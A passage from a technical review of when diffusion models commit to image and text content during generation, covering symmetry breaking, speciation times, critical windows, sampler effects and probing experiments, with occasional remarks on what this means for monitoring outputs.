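The formula accounted for about two thirds of the variance in the later activity. The remaining third includes whatever is new and anything a linear formula can't predict. Each feature has a time course, and 64% act mainly in one of the five intervals between points. When Yeung and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the original activity instead, only 4% of its features did.

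To check these time courses, Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt at one of four known steps and looked at the five features that changed most. Those features' time courses identified the correct step in 60% of 1,160 cases, compared with 25% by chance. Separate autoencoders for each point, trained on the same r_i, can also identify when a change happened, and do it well, but they can't follow a feature from one point to the next. Yeung and colleagues leave open whether their features cause the changes they track. Repeating the style edits with these features would help show whether the early failures came from poor matching.

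*SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) used one dictionary for four blocks and all 50 steps of SDXL, and found that the activity for a concept moves during generation from an early block in the shrinking half of the network towards the bottleneck and the enlarging half. If Stable Diffusion v1.4 behaves similarly, an edit at the bottleneck alone might fail because the relevant activity has moved elsewhere. On 142 prompts chosen to test for nudity, suppressing features in all four blocks reduced the number of images flagged by a detector from 59 to 1. This edit wasn't limited to one part of the run, so it doesn't show when nudity becomes fixed.

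### Descriptions in ordinary language

A dictionary of object names can't express that a scene is viewed from above or lit from behind. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about the final image from the internal activity of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They used about 2.5 million question-and-answer pairs covering 500,000 generations. Half of the test questions were about details the prompt left unspecified, such as the colour of a letter when the prompt asked only for "capital letter a".

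The earliest step they tested was step 6 of 28. By their noise settings, the signal fraction there is only about 0.01. On the unprompted details, the results were as follows:

| Information used to answer at step 6 | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Internal activity of the same generation | 66.6% |
| The clean prediction, shown to a vision-language model | 43.5% |
| Internal activity of a different generation | 37.5% |
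| No internal activity | 35.9% |

The last two rows provide the kind of baseline that the overlap of 0.26 lacks. More than a third of the answers could be guessed, but the score was 29 percentage points higher with activity from the right generation than with activity from the wrong one. A language model given the prompt but no activity also did worse. These results are stronger evidence than the overlap that a diffusion model's activity contains details of the final image before they are visible, although they come from step 6, not the first step.

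Accuracy on questions about layout, lighting and viewpoint rose only slightly after step 6, while accuracy on textures, clothing, colours and the exact type of an object rose much more. This fits the view that layout becomes readable first. However, Yamamoto and colleagues give the guessing baselines for all questions together, so guesses based on typical arrangements could still account for part of the high early score on layout. They also point out that a low score may mean that the language model failed to extract information that was there.

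### Choices that the prompt leaves open

If everything were readable at the start, a simple probe should predict early on whether "a photo of a person" will show a man or a woman. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) tested this in Stable Diffusion v1.5. They generated images from prompts that didn't mention gender, labelled the images with a classifier, and trained a probe for every layer and step.

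The probes worked best on activity recorded just after self-attention layers, where different parts of the image exchange information, and less well after cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters. Zaleska and colleagues suggest that self-attention combines scattered cues from the noise, such as a hairstyle in one place and lipstick in another, into a consistent person.

However, the probes were much less accurate during the early steps, so the team began steering only after the first 15 steps, when accuracy was well above chance. The starting noise may determine the person's gender in principle, even if the outcome is hard to read from the start. The probes could have missed some early information because the team averaged the activity over all image positions before training them.

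Gender could still be changed after it became readable in the model's activity. To make the images more balanced, Zaleska and colleagues pushed that activity towards "man" or "woman", choosing the direction at random for each batch. The original model's imbalance was equivalent to a 90–10 split between the genders. Steering after cross-attention reduced it to about 76–24, and steering after self-attention in the same parts of the network reduced it to about 56–44.

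## The view that choices are made in short, sharp intervals

Zaleska and colleagues' probes predicted a person's gender much better after 15 steps than during the first few. Theories of critical windows, most of them from statistical physics, predict rapid changes like this. In these theories, noise hides each choice for the first part of a run. The model then makes the choice within a short interval, after which random noise can no longer reverse it.

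### Symmetry breaking

In hot iron, the magnetic directions of the atoms cancel out. As the iron cools, they line up in one direction, although the laws of physics favour no particular direction. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking, and Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, found the same mathematics in diffusion models.

Their simplest dataset contains only two numbers, −1 and 1, in equal proportions. Early in generation, the state behaves like a ball in a valley centred on 0, rolling back when noise pushes it to one side. When the signal fraction reaches √2 − 1 (about 0.41), the valley floor at 0 becomes a ridge with a new valley on either side. Random pushes around that moment largely determine where the state ends up, because the pull towards 0 cancels earlier pushes and later ones rarely carry the state back over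 the ridge.

Raya and Ambrogioni looked for this pattern in models of handwritten digits, faces and other small images. They started generation partway through, giving the network pure noise in place of the slightly cleaner image it would normally receive at that point. On all five datasets, image quality barely changed until the starting point passed a threshold, and then fell sharply. They also tried starting from samples of a bell curve fitted to noisy training images. For 64-pixel faces made in ten steps, skipping the first 60% of the schedule this way improved the FID score from 36.7 to 23.8. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better.

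These results show that the earliest part of the run contributes little. They are weaker evidence for a sudden split, because that part would also contribute little in a gradual process, while the state is nearly all noise. The shape of the valleys in trained models provides more direct evidence. Along a path between two half-finished images, one valley became two, but considerably later than the threshold in the quality test. Raya and Ambrogioni suggest that there are several splits, an early one that affects the whole dataset and later ones between individual images.

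### Two clusters, worked through

The timing of a split can be calculated exactly for simple data. Suppose the data form two equally common Gaussian clusters in a space of many dimensions, centred at μ and −μ. Each cluster has variance 1 in every direction, and μ has length 20. The noisy state at time t is

x_t = e^(−t) · x_0 + √(1−e^(−2t)) · z

where z is Gaussian noise. Time t is 0 for clean data and large for noise, so generation runs from high t to low t. The signal fraction ᾱ is e^(−2t).

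How well can an observer guess the cluster from x_t?

1. The noisy clusters have their centres at e^(−t)μ and −e^(−t)μ.
2. Their variance is e^(−2t) from the data plus 1 − e^(−2t) from the noise, which always adds up to 1.
3. Only the position along the line through the two centres helps to tell the clusters apart. On that line, each centre lies 20e^(−t) from the midpoint.
4. The best guess is the nearer centre. It is wrong only when the state has strayed past the midpoint, so it is right with probability Φ(20e^(−t)), where Φ(a) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below a.

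| Time t | Signal fraction | Distance from centre to midpoint | Best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00005 | 0.13 | 55% |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 0.37 | 64% |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 1.00 | 84% |
| 2 | 0.018 | 2.71 | 99.7% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 7.36 | almost 100% |

The centre of the window is at t = ln 20 ≈ 3, where the distance from each centre to the midpoint equals the spread of the clusters. The accuracy of the guess rises from 60% to 99% between t = 4.4 and t = 2.2. If μ were 100 times as long, the same rise would happen between t = 9.0 and t = 6.8. Moving the clusters farther apart therefore makes the window earlier but no wider. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) proves bounds on such a window that are centred near ln‖μ‖ and don't depend on the number of dimensions.

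Whether 2.2 units of t is a short window depends on how time is measured. If the image stays at full strength, as in Tinaz and colleagues' notation, the noise has a standard deviation of 55 at t = 4 and 7 at t = 2, so the same window looks long when time is measured by the noise level itself. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (Handke, Stančević and colleagues, 2026) shows that as the number of dimensions d grows, the transition becomes sharper relative to the whole run when time is measured logarithmically, but spreads over a range proportional to √d when it is measured by noise level. The number of denoising steps inside a window therefore depends on how the sampler spaces its noise levels.

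### Speciation and collapse

Real images don't come with known cluster centres, so *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2024) uses the covariance matrix of the data, which records how pixels vary together. Its largest eigenvalue, Λ, is the variance along the direction in which the images differ most. If the dataset consists of two very different classes, that direction should roughly separate them.

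In the noisy state, the data contribute Λe^(−2t) to the variance along this direction, and the noise contributes about 1. The two are equal at

t_S = ½ ln Λ

which Biroli and colleagues call the speciation time. Before generation reaches it, a run could still end in either class. Afterwards, the run almost always stays in one class while the details develop. For the two clusters above, Λ is 1 + 20² = 401, so t_S is again 3.0.

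To test the formula, Biroli and colleagues trained models on five datasets with two classes each, such as pandas and seashores. They ran a generation to time t, made two copies of the state and finished each copy with different random noise. A classifier checked whether both copies ended in the same class. Agreement rose from 50% (chance) to nearly 100% the later they copied the state. In their calculations for two Gaussian clusters, the copies agree about 77.5% of the time at t_S. The last column of the table converts their predicted times into signal fractions, using ᾱ = 1/Λ.

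| Dataset | Numbers per image | Λ | Predicted t_S | Signal fraction at t_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1,024 | 7.66 | 1.02 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 16.72 | 1.41 | 0.06 |
| ImageNet, 16 pixels wide | 768 | 3.05 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| ImageNet, 32 pixels wide | 3,072 | 12.11 | 1.25 | 0.08 |
| LSUN | 12,288 | 60.52 | 2.05 | 0.02 |

When Biroli and colleagues divided each time by the predicted t_S, the agreement curves for the five datasets looked much alike, so the formula accounts for most of the difference between datasets. It is less reliable for predicting an exact time, because setting Λe^(−2t) equal to 1 is a convention. Biroli and colleagues say that another number of similar size would do when Λ is large, but for the smallest images, where Λ is only 3, using 2 instead of 1 would move t_S from 0.56 to 0.21.

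The two ImageNet rows also show why decision times for small images don't apply to large ones. Doubling the width and height roughly quadruples Λ, and the predicted signal fraction falls from 0.33 to 0.08. A larger image has more pixels with evidence about its class, so the class remains detectable under heavier noise.

In the copying experiment, the share of restarts that end in a class equals the probability of that class given the noisy state, provided the model is perfect and the sampler is random (Khilar, 2026, *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*). If half the restarts from some state would become pandas and half seashores, no monitor can predict the class from that state better than a coin toss. The equality doesn't hold for a deterministic sampler.

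Biroli and colleagues also describe a later transition called collapse. A denoiser that fits a finite training set perfectly would eventually pull each run towards a single training example and reproduce it. For Gaussian data of variance 1, with n examples of d numbers each, their formula gives collapse at a signal fraction of 1 − n^(−2/d). With 50,000 examples of 3,072 numbers, as in a small colour image, collapse happens at a signal fraction of 0.007. Delaying it to 0.5 would take 2^1536 examples, a 463-digit number.

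Large image generators usually avoid collapse because their networks learn a smoother approximation of the perfect denoiser. Biroli and colleagues had to train on small datasets to study it, with 200 images for LSUN and 2,000 for ImageNet. The theory's "perfect model" is therefore an idealisation, and it would make a poor product because it would only copy its training data.

### Images built from parts

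Unlike Gaussian clusters, which have no internal structure, images contain parts within parts, such as a leopard's head, the eyes in that head, and the edges of those eyes. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart, 2024) studied the effect of this structure by adding noise to real ImageNet pictures and denoising them with a model that received no class label. With little noise, only details changed. When the noise reached about half of the model's 1,000 steps, the class of the restored image suddenly stopped matching the original.

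Some details survived even when the class changed. A leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, and a car's headlights became the armrests of a sofa. To measure this, Sclocchi and colleagues passed the original and restored images through a classifier and compared its activity layer by layer. Similarity in the last layer, which represents the class, dropped sharply at the transition. Similarity in the early layers, which respond to local features, fell smoothly and was higher than last-layer similarity from then on.

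In an experiment by Sclocchi and colleagues, local details could survive noise that erased the class. A state early in generation may therefore already contain the shape of an eye before the kind of animal is decided. Sclocchi and colleagues explicitly disagree with earlier work, which had concluded that heavy noise leaves only large-scale features intact. Their result is also a problem for the view that content settles before detail.

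They explain the pattern with an artificial dataset shaped like a tree. A class at the top produces two parts, each part produces two smaller parts, and so on down to a row of visible symbols. One version has ten levels and 32 possible symbols, with eight ways to write each symbol as a pair. Only a quarter of all possible pairs are therefore valid, which helps an ideal denoiser to correct errors. If p is its average confidence in the correct symbol at one level, then its confidence one level up is approximately

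p′ = (p² + 0.007·(1−p²)) / (p² + 0.25·(1−p²))

Starting from 35% at the bottom and applying this formula ten times gives 97% confidence in the correct class. Starting from 25% gives 3%, which is no better than picking one of 32 classes at random. The threshold is about 29%. A small change in noise can therefore determine whether the class is recoverable, while only slightly changing confidence in each visible symbol.

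The tree also implies that distant parts of a picture should change together near the transition, because they depend on the same class. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports this in real images, using 344 starting pictures and 128 noisy restorations of each. Changes became linked across the whole picture at 60–70% of the maximum noising time, around the point where the class changed. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that theories based on simple clusters don't predict that linked regions will grow in this way. The two-cluster calculation can therefore explain why a class settles quickly, but not how the parts of an image become consistent.

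### Critical windows for different features

*Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) gives a more general account of how one choice follows another. Suppose someone adds noise to pictures of brown cats and then denoises them. With little noise, the results are still brown cats. With more noise, they are cats of any colour, and with more still, they are animals of any kind. The critical window for colour lies between the noise levels that give brown cats and those that give cats of any colour. Generation runs from high noise to low, so it settles "cat" before "brown".

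The middle stage exists only if some noise level hides the difference between brown cats and other cats but not the difference between cats and other animals. Li and Chen prove that the restored images then resemble cats in general, if the data consist of groups that each have a single, well-behaved peak. Li, Karan and Chen later proved a stronger version that does not need this condition and also covers models that generate text. But if brown cats differ from other cats as much as they differ from dogs, there may be no such noise level, and then the theorem does not apply.

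Li and Chen tried the procedure on Stable Diffusion 2.1, using 250 pictures of cars and 200 portraits of laboratory technicians. They used CLIP to label each picture before and after the procedure. The table gives their noise steps as the share of a normal run completed.

| Feature | Share of the run completed | How often the feature matched the original |
|---|---|---|
| Background of the car | 2–4% | Fell by 25% as noise increased |
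| Size of the car | 2–6% | Fell by 15% |
| Colour of the car | 6–10% | Fell less sharply |
| Gender of the technician | 16–20% | Fell from over 80% to about 50% |

Gender gives the clearest result, because chance would produce 50% with two equally common labels. The car results are rougher. The tests stopped at the noise level that corresponds to 2% of a run, so the windows for background and size may begin earlier. CLIP also had to label each background as a city, a road or a field, although the prompt asked for an empty street, so some of the apparent changes may be labelling errors.

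Khilar ran a more careful test on CIFAR-10 images, pausing 320 generations at 12 noise levels and restarting each one 12 times from every level. A class counted as settled once at least 11 of the 12 restarts matched the original outcome, at that noise level and all lower ones. The choice between vehicle and animal settled earlier than the exact class, at about twice the noise level.

This supports the predicted order, but a factor of two is small. In the two-cluster calculation, the noise level must fall about ninefold for the best guess to improve from 60% to 99%. If real classes behave similarly, the windows for "animal" and "horse" overlap for roughly two thirds of their length on a logarithmic scale. Overlapping windows are harder to distinguish from gradual settling than the phrase "short, sharp intervals" suggests.

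Handke and colleagues also allow for overlap. They track how uncertain the class is given the noisy state, and show that in theory this uncertainty changes fastest around speciation. In the image model EDM2-XS and in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the fastest change fell in the range of noise where class-specific features emerged. But with many classes, each pair can separate at its own time, so the total uncertainty may go through one broad transition instead of several separate ones.

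### When a model needs the whole picture

A different account of critical windows concerns how much of the surrounding image the model needs to denoise each part. Once a picture is clearly a dog, the model can restore a noisy nose from the surrounding head. While the animal is still undecided, the model needs more distant parts of the picture to make the nose fit the rest. *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this loss of locality coincides with symmetry breaking.

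The researchers tested two diffusion transformers, DiT-XL, which generates images of ImageNet classes, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They made a "local" version of each model by limiting self-attention so that patches of the image could exchange information only with their neighbours. At every noise level, they measured how much the prediction changed when they removed the class label or prompt, and when they switched to local attention. On a time scale from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished image), both effects were largest near 0.2 in DiT-XL and concentrated close to 1 in Stable Diffusion 3.

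They also added noise to finished images and denoised them without a label. DiT-XL began to produce the wrong class at a diffusion time of about 0.5. The error in individual pixels rose smoothly through the same range, so it did not show when the class changed. In Stable Diffusion 3, the class changed only when the noise was close to its maximum.

When DiT-XL received the class label for only a tenth of the run, it produced the right class most often if that interval began near 0.4. When the model used full attention for only part of the run, the best interval was also centred near 0.4. When it used local attention throughout and was asked for a golden retriever, it produced a patchwork of small dogs merging into each other.

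The two transitions therefore coincide within each kind of test, but for DiT-XL their timing differs between the kinds of test. The predictions change most near 0.2, while the finished images depend most on what happens around 0.4 to 0.5. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as inefficiency, because DiT-XL still uses the label and distant patches after the class no longer depends on them. A large change in a prediction is thus poor evidence that a choice is still open.

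The local models were also not strictly local, because information can travel across the image from neighbour to neighbour over several layers. Zhang and colleagues predict that stronger models settle the class closer to pure noise. Their comparison fits that prediction but can't establish it, because the two models also differ in training data, image size and prompt type.

### Unequal classes, imperfect models and continuous features

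The image of a ball on a ridge fits two equally common outcomes. Khilar shows that unequal classes behave differently. If three quarters of the data belong to one class, the single valley gradually shifts towards that class, with no moment of perfect balance. A separate valley for the rarer class appears later, at a lower noise level than if the classes were equally common.

*Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) describes how Achilli and colleagues extended this analysis to classes that share an average image and differ only in their patterns. Two classes merge when the average evidence for the correct one becomes about as small as the random variation in that evidence. This criterion also gives successive speciation times for classes within classes. The classes must still be clearly distinguishable at low noise, which is a reasonable assumption for cats and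 trucks but less so for many judgements about style or mood.

Most of the theory also assumes a nearly perfect denoiser. Khilar compared two trained models with the timing implied by their training data. EDM, a model from NVIDIA, matched that timing once he corrected for the model producing some classes too often. An older DDPM model settled classes about 20% too late. Small errors can matter most near a split. *Score Shocks* (Sarkar, 2026) treats the boundary between two clusters like a shock wave in a fluid and shows that errors in the denoiser grow exponentially near it. For two equal clusters, this method gives the same speciation time as Biroli and colleagues'.

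Prompts also limit the theory. Biroli and colleagues calculated when an unprompted model chooses between classes, but a user who asks for a dog has already made that choice. The remaining windows are for details the prompt leaves open, such as the gender of a laboratory technician.

Many of those open features, such as colour, height and orientation, vary continuously. Li and Chen give the example of an orange car, which should need less added noise to come back red or yellow than to come back purple. Their theorems apply only to clearly separated groups, so the moment at which a car's colour becomes fixed depends on how large a difference the experimenter counts as a change.

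## Why the methods give different dates for the same decision

Much of the disagreement between the three views comes from dating different events. For example, Tinaz and colleagues could read an object's rough position while an edit could still move the object.

The first-step view and the physics account conflict over whether the outcome exists before a critical window. In the first-step view, the seed already contains much of the layout, whereas in the physics account, the state at that stage gives almost no information about the final class. Both can't be true of the same run, and which one is true depends largely on the sampler.

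### Deterministic and random samplers

Beyler and Bach (2026), in *Weighted Adjoint Matching*, compared random and deterministic samplers on data with two clusters. For each state at each noise level, they plotted the probability that a run passing through it would end in the upper cluster. With the random sampler, most states could lead to either cluster until a window partway through the run, whereas with the deterministic sampler each state led to only one cluster from the start.

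In theory, both samplers produce the same distribution of states at every noise level. They differ in how they connect the states at one noise level to those at the next.

In the earlier two-cluster example, the best guess from the state of a random run at a signal fraction of 0.0003 is right 64% of the time. But in a deterministic run, symmetry keeps the state on the side of the midpoint where it began, so an observer who knows where the centres are can name the cluster from the seed with certainty.

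Beyler and Bach's random sampler adds enough noise to make the finished sample statistically independent of the seed. With samplers that add less noise, the finished sample should still depend partly on the seed.

They also retrained a model to score higher on a measure that favoured one cluster, while allowing almost no change to the run before a chosen point. When that point was at a signal fraction of 0.1, the model raised its score partly by sending more runs to the favoured cluster. When it was at 0.5 or later, the retraining no longer changed the balance between the clusters.

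Large image models provide evidence for the deterministic case. In *Same Seed, Different Picture?*, Duan, Feng and colleagues (2026) split the starting noise of four models, including FLUX.1-dev, into a coarse part (the average of each 2-by-2 block) and a fine remainder. They redrew one part, kept the other and the prompt, and ran the 50-step sampler again. To isolate the seed's contribution, they subtracted the average over many seeds from each clean prediction. They compared the two runs' early predictions on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation.

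The composition survived when the fine noise was replaced (similarity 0.86–0.98) but was lost when the coarse noise was replaced (similarity within 0.04 of zero). So whether the composition appears nearly fixed at the first step depends on which noise is replaced.

The seed determines the image only for a given number of steps. With 4 steps instead of 50, FLUX.1-dev can turn the same seed into a picture of a different person. Duan and colleagues started few-step samplers from the state that the 50-step run had reached at a signal fraction of about 0.012. This reduced the difference from the 50-step image by 25–52%, so much of the divergence had arisen while the state was still almost pure noise.

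The sampler can also affect whether a run settles on a class at all, and a run that never settles has no decision time to measure. *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (2026) shows that DDIM ends between two clusters more often than the random DDPM sampler does, and that adding random steps late in the run helps prevent this.

### Fixed by the seed but hard to read

If the seed settles everything in a deterministic run, the useful question is how much of the outcome an observer can extract from it. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeds to Semantics*, prove that the usual measure of information can't answer this. Let Y be the class of the finished image and X_t the state at time t. Since X_t determines Y, no uncertainty about Y remains once X_t is known, and

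I(X_t; Y) = H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the class before anyone sees the state. The information is therefore at its maximum at every step, including the first. A perfect observer could always name the class, but a real classifier may be unable to learn such a complicated rule.

Chen and colleagues therefore trained a new classifier for each of several points in the run. They generated small images with 100-step DDIM and sorted the runs by how confidently an image classifier labelled the result. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing among the ten classes would be right 10% of the time.

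| State given to the classifier | Most clearly labelled tenth of images | Least clearly labelled tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 47.0% | 18.1% |
| Halfway through the run | 56.9% | 21.8% |
| Finished image | 98.3% | 41.4% |

The classifier could identify the class from pure noise for nearly half of the clearest images. The least clear images are harder to interpret because their labels were doubtful even at the end. The images were also only 32 pixels wide and came from a model without prompts, so the figures may not apply to large generators.

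A comparison on faces supports the idea that the sampler makes the outcome predictable from the seed. A classifier given the seed of a DDIM run predicted with 60.9% accuracy whether the finished face would be smiling. When Chen and colleagues instead added fresh noise to finished faces until they had the same signal fraction as the seed, accuracy was 50.4%, about chance. The outcome can therefore be more predictable from one state than from another with the same signal fraction.

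Accuracy generally rose smoothly during the run. This doesn't rule out critical windows, because accuracy is an average over many runs and could rise smoothly even if the decision became readable abruptly at a different time in each run.

### Neighbouring seeds with different outcomes

A deterministic run has only one ending, but a slightly different seed may lead to another. Reichherzer, in *Early Semantic Commitment in Diffusion Sampling*, used this fact to look for the first sign of a decision. The method has three stages:

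1. Pair each seed with a close neighbour and run deterministic DDIM on both.
2. Label the pair "stable" if the two outputs have the same semantic outcome, and "flipped" if they don't.
3. Go back through the runs and find when the flipped pairs begin to differ from the stable ones.

The distance between the two noisy states distinguished flipped from stable pairs only at a signal fraction of around 10⁻². The clean predictions distinguished them earlier, at about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, a signal fraction roughly 60 times smaller. This earlier measure, which Reichherzer calls a "transverse secant defect", is based on how the prediction responds to the small difference between the seeds.

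The states probably lag behind the predictions because DDIM gives the clean prediction little weight early on. The formula for the next state multiplies the clean prediction by √ᾱ, which is 0.013 at the earlier point and 0.1 at the later one, so an early disagreement between two predictions barely moves the states apart at first.

The early signal is a difference between groups that can overlap almost completely, so it doesn't predict what will happen to a single pair. Suppose a measurement averages 0 in stable pairs and 0.2 in flipped pairs, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. With 10,000 pairs of each kind, the difference between the averages would be unmistakable, but classifying a single pair by this measurement would give the right answer only 54% of the time.

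Reichherzer's probe became useful for single pairs only at larger signal fractions. Its accuracy closely matched a calculation based on the distance between the groups relative to their spread, so its early failures were probably due to overlap between the groups rather than poor training.

Even a perfect early probe of this kind would be of limited use to a monitor, because it would show that a small change to the seed could alter the outcome, but not whether the outcome was harmful.

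### A test that always succeeds

If a process is deterministic, stopping a run partway and checking whether it reaches the same result when continued cannot show when a decision was made. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain why in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, which studied autoregressive language models that always choose the most likely next token. If such a model restarts from the middle of its own answer, it chooses the same remaining tokens as before, so the final answer matches from every starting point, including the first token.

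DDIM has the same problem, because a saved state continued with the same prompt and remaining steps produces the same image every time. In Biroli and colleagues' copying experiment, described in the previous section, agreement between the copies was informative because each copy received different random noise. With DDIM, the copies would agree even if the experimenter made them at the start, when the image is still pure noise.

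A DDIM run has only one possible ending from any given state. An experimenter can finish the same state with a random sampler to see what else could have come from it under that sampler.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by calculating the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" at every token before the answer. They counted the model as committed once the eventual answer had a probability of at least 88% relative to the other and stayed ahead afterwards. On simple arithmetic questions, Qwen3-4B reached this point an average of 17 to 31 tokens before its answer appeared. But an observer couldn't identify this point when it happened, because the definition requires the lead to last for the rest of the run.

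### Converting steps to signal fraction

Papers often date decisions by step number, but the same number can mean very different amounts of noise. Take step 490 of 1,000, counting down to the finished image. In the linear schedule that Chen and colleagues used, training removes a small share β of the signal's variance at each step, and β grows evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. The signal fraction is what remains:

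ᾱ = (1−β_0) · (1−β_1) · … · (1−β_490) = 0.086

On the straight path of a rectified-flow model, step 490 corresponds to t = 0.49:

ᾱ = 0.51² / (0.51² + 0.49²) = 0.52

The second state has six times the signal fraction of the first. Many flow samplers also apply a "time shift", which places more steps close to the noise. For instance, a shift by a factor of 3 replaces t with 3t/(1+2t). The table compares the signal fractions reached by three samplers.

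| Share of the run completed | Linear schedule | Straight path, even steps | Straight path, shifted by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0003 | 0.012 | 0.0014 |
| 30% | 0.008 | 0.16 | 0.020 |
| 50% | 0.086 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Reichherzer's factor of 60 converts to a smaller gap on the linear schedule, where the two signals would appear after about 7% and 32% of the run.

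The spacing of sampler steps also affects the prompt-switching experiments, because Sammani and colleagues kept each model's own sampler settings. Their crossing point of 0.53 for accessories in SD 3.5 corresponds to a signal fraction of 0.44 if the steps are evenly spaced along the path, but only 0.08 if the sampler shifts them by a factor of 3. They found that flow models lock decisions earlier, but this may therefore not hold when the models are compared at equal noise.

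Signal fractions aren't fully comparable between image sizes either, as the ImageNet results in the previous section showed. Under Duan and colleagues' idealised assumptions, a signal fraction of 0.012 in one image corresponds to 0.003 in an image twice as wide and twice as tall.

### What a claim about timing has to name

"The layout is decided at the first step" is too vague to test. A well-posed claim names four things:

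- **The property**, including how finely the experimenter divides the outcomes. Handke and colleagues can date decisions at different levels of abstraction by changing how they group the classes.
- **The sampler**, including the number of steps and whether it adds fresh noise.
- **The noise level**, preferably as a signal fraction and with the size of the image.
- **The reader or the intervention**, with the success rate that counts as "readable" or "open".

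Duan and colleagues generated images 1,024 pixels wide with FLUX.1-dev, using the standard 50-step deterministic sampler. They compared the seed's contribution to the model's prediction of the clean image with its contribution to the finished image. For the coarsest patterns, the similarity between the two contributions reached 0.5 before the signal fraction had risen to 0.003, but for the finest patterns it did so only after the fraction had passed 0.02.

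## The case that text diffusion follows the same pattern

The spectral explanation for the order of decisions in images has no obvious counterpart in text, because a sentence has no broad patches of light and dark that could emerge before its detail. The theory of critical windows is easier to apply to text. It requires only that a choice leave traces at many positions, and a half-finished text can contain such traces, as a noisy picture can.

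### Speciation in strings of symbols

Takahashi, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models*, derived speciation and collapse for very simple "texts" of N symbols, each either +1 or −1. The texts fall into two classes, with symbols that average m in one class and −m in the other. Within a class, the symbols are independent. If m is 0.8, nine in ten symbols are +1 in the first class and nine in ten are −1 in the second. Noise flips symbols at random. Θ is the correlation between a noisy symbol and the original, so the two match with probability (1+Θ)/2.

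In this model, speciation happens when

Θ² = 1/Λ

where Λ is again the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, roughly N·m² for two equally common classes. For images, the square of the same correlation is the signal fraction, so this is the condition that Biroli and colleagues found for continuous data.

With 10,000 symbols and m = 0.8, Λ is about 6,400 and Θ is 0.0125, so a noisy symbol matches the original 50.6% of the time. A single symbol gives almost no evidence of the class, but the sum of all 10,000 averages 100 in one class and −100 in the other, with a standard deviation of 100. Guessing the class from the sign of the sum is right 84% of the time, as in the two-cluster calculation for images.

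Takahashi and colleagues also calculated how often two copies of a noisy state end in the same class. At the predicted speciation time, the rate was 77.0% for all four string lengths they tried, close to the 77.5% for Gaussian clusters. This rate measures openness because it depends on what fresh randomness can still change.

Their tests on real data are less direct. They trained a discrete diffusion model on black-and-white images of the handwritten digits 1 and 8. The formula predicts a split 41% of the way through generation, and the runs for the two digits did diverge at about that point. But the researchers told the model which digit to draw, so the test shows when two different requests lead to different states, not when a model without labels settles on a digit. For three pairs of digits, they also compared copying curves, which crossed at the predicted time. They computed those curves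 from the training images, without running the network.

Collapse, where a perfect model starts to reproduce one training example, also occurs in discrete diffusion. Delaying it until the end of a run requires more than exp(N·H) training examples, where N is the number of symbols in a string and H is the entropy of one symbol (0.325 when m = 0.8). For strings of 100 symbols, that is about 10¹⁴ examples. The team tested this on lists of 1,128 yes-or-no tags describing movies, because collapse is hard to observe in strongly correlated data such as digits. Words in a text are also strongly correlated, so this result is weak evidence about language.

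The theory's setup still differs considerably from a language model. It has two symbols instead of a vocabulary, and its noise replaces symbols at random, which is closer to DiffusionGemma's noise than to LLaDA's.

### How many tokens carry the choice

Li, Karan and Chen provide a result for masking. Suppose a model can produce only two equally likely texts, which differ in d positions. If a random share p of the positions is visible, how likely is it that an observer can't yet tell which text is coming?

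1. A visible position where the two texts agree gives no information.
2. A visible position where they differ identifies the text immediately.
3. The observer is therefore in the dark only if all d differing positions are still blank, which has probability (1−p)^d.

| Share of tokens visible | d = 1 | d = 5 | d = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 8% |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
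| 50% | 50% | 3% | almost 0% |

If the texts differ in 50 positions, the choice between them is nearly always settled by the time a tenth of the tokens are visible. If they differ in only one position, the chance that the choice is still unsettled is 1−p, where p is the fraction of tokens visible, so it falls steadily until all the tokens are visible.

Li, Karan and Chen define the window with a tolerance ε. In this example, it opens when the chance of not knowing drops to 1−ε and closes when it drops to ε². With ε at 10%, the window for d = 1 runs from 10% of tokens visible to 99%. For d = 50 it runs from 0.2% to 8.8%, and for d = 500 it closes before 1% are visible. The window's width shrinks in proportion to 1/d.

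As with the Gaussian clusters, though, the window hardly narrows on a logarithmic scale as d increases. For any large d, the visible share grows a little over fortyfold from the start of the window to its end.

Within a single run, the switch is always instantaneous because it happens when the first differing token appears. The value of d affects how early this happens and how much the timing varies between runs. A choice that affects many tokens, such as the subject of an essay, should therefore settle suddenly and near the start. But a one-word choice can settle at any point, so we couldn't tell in advance which steps to monitor.

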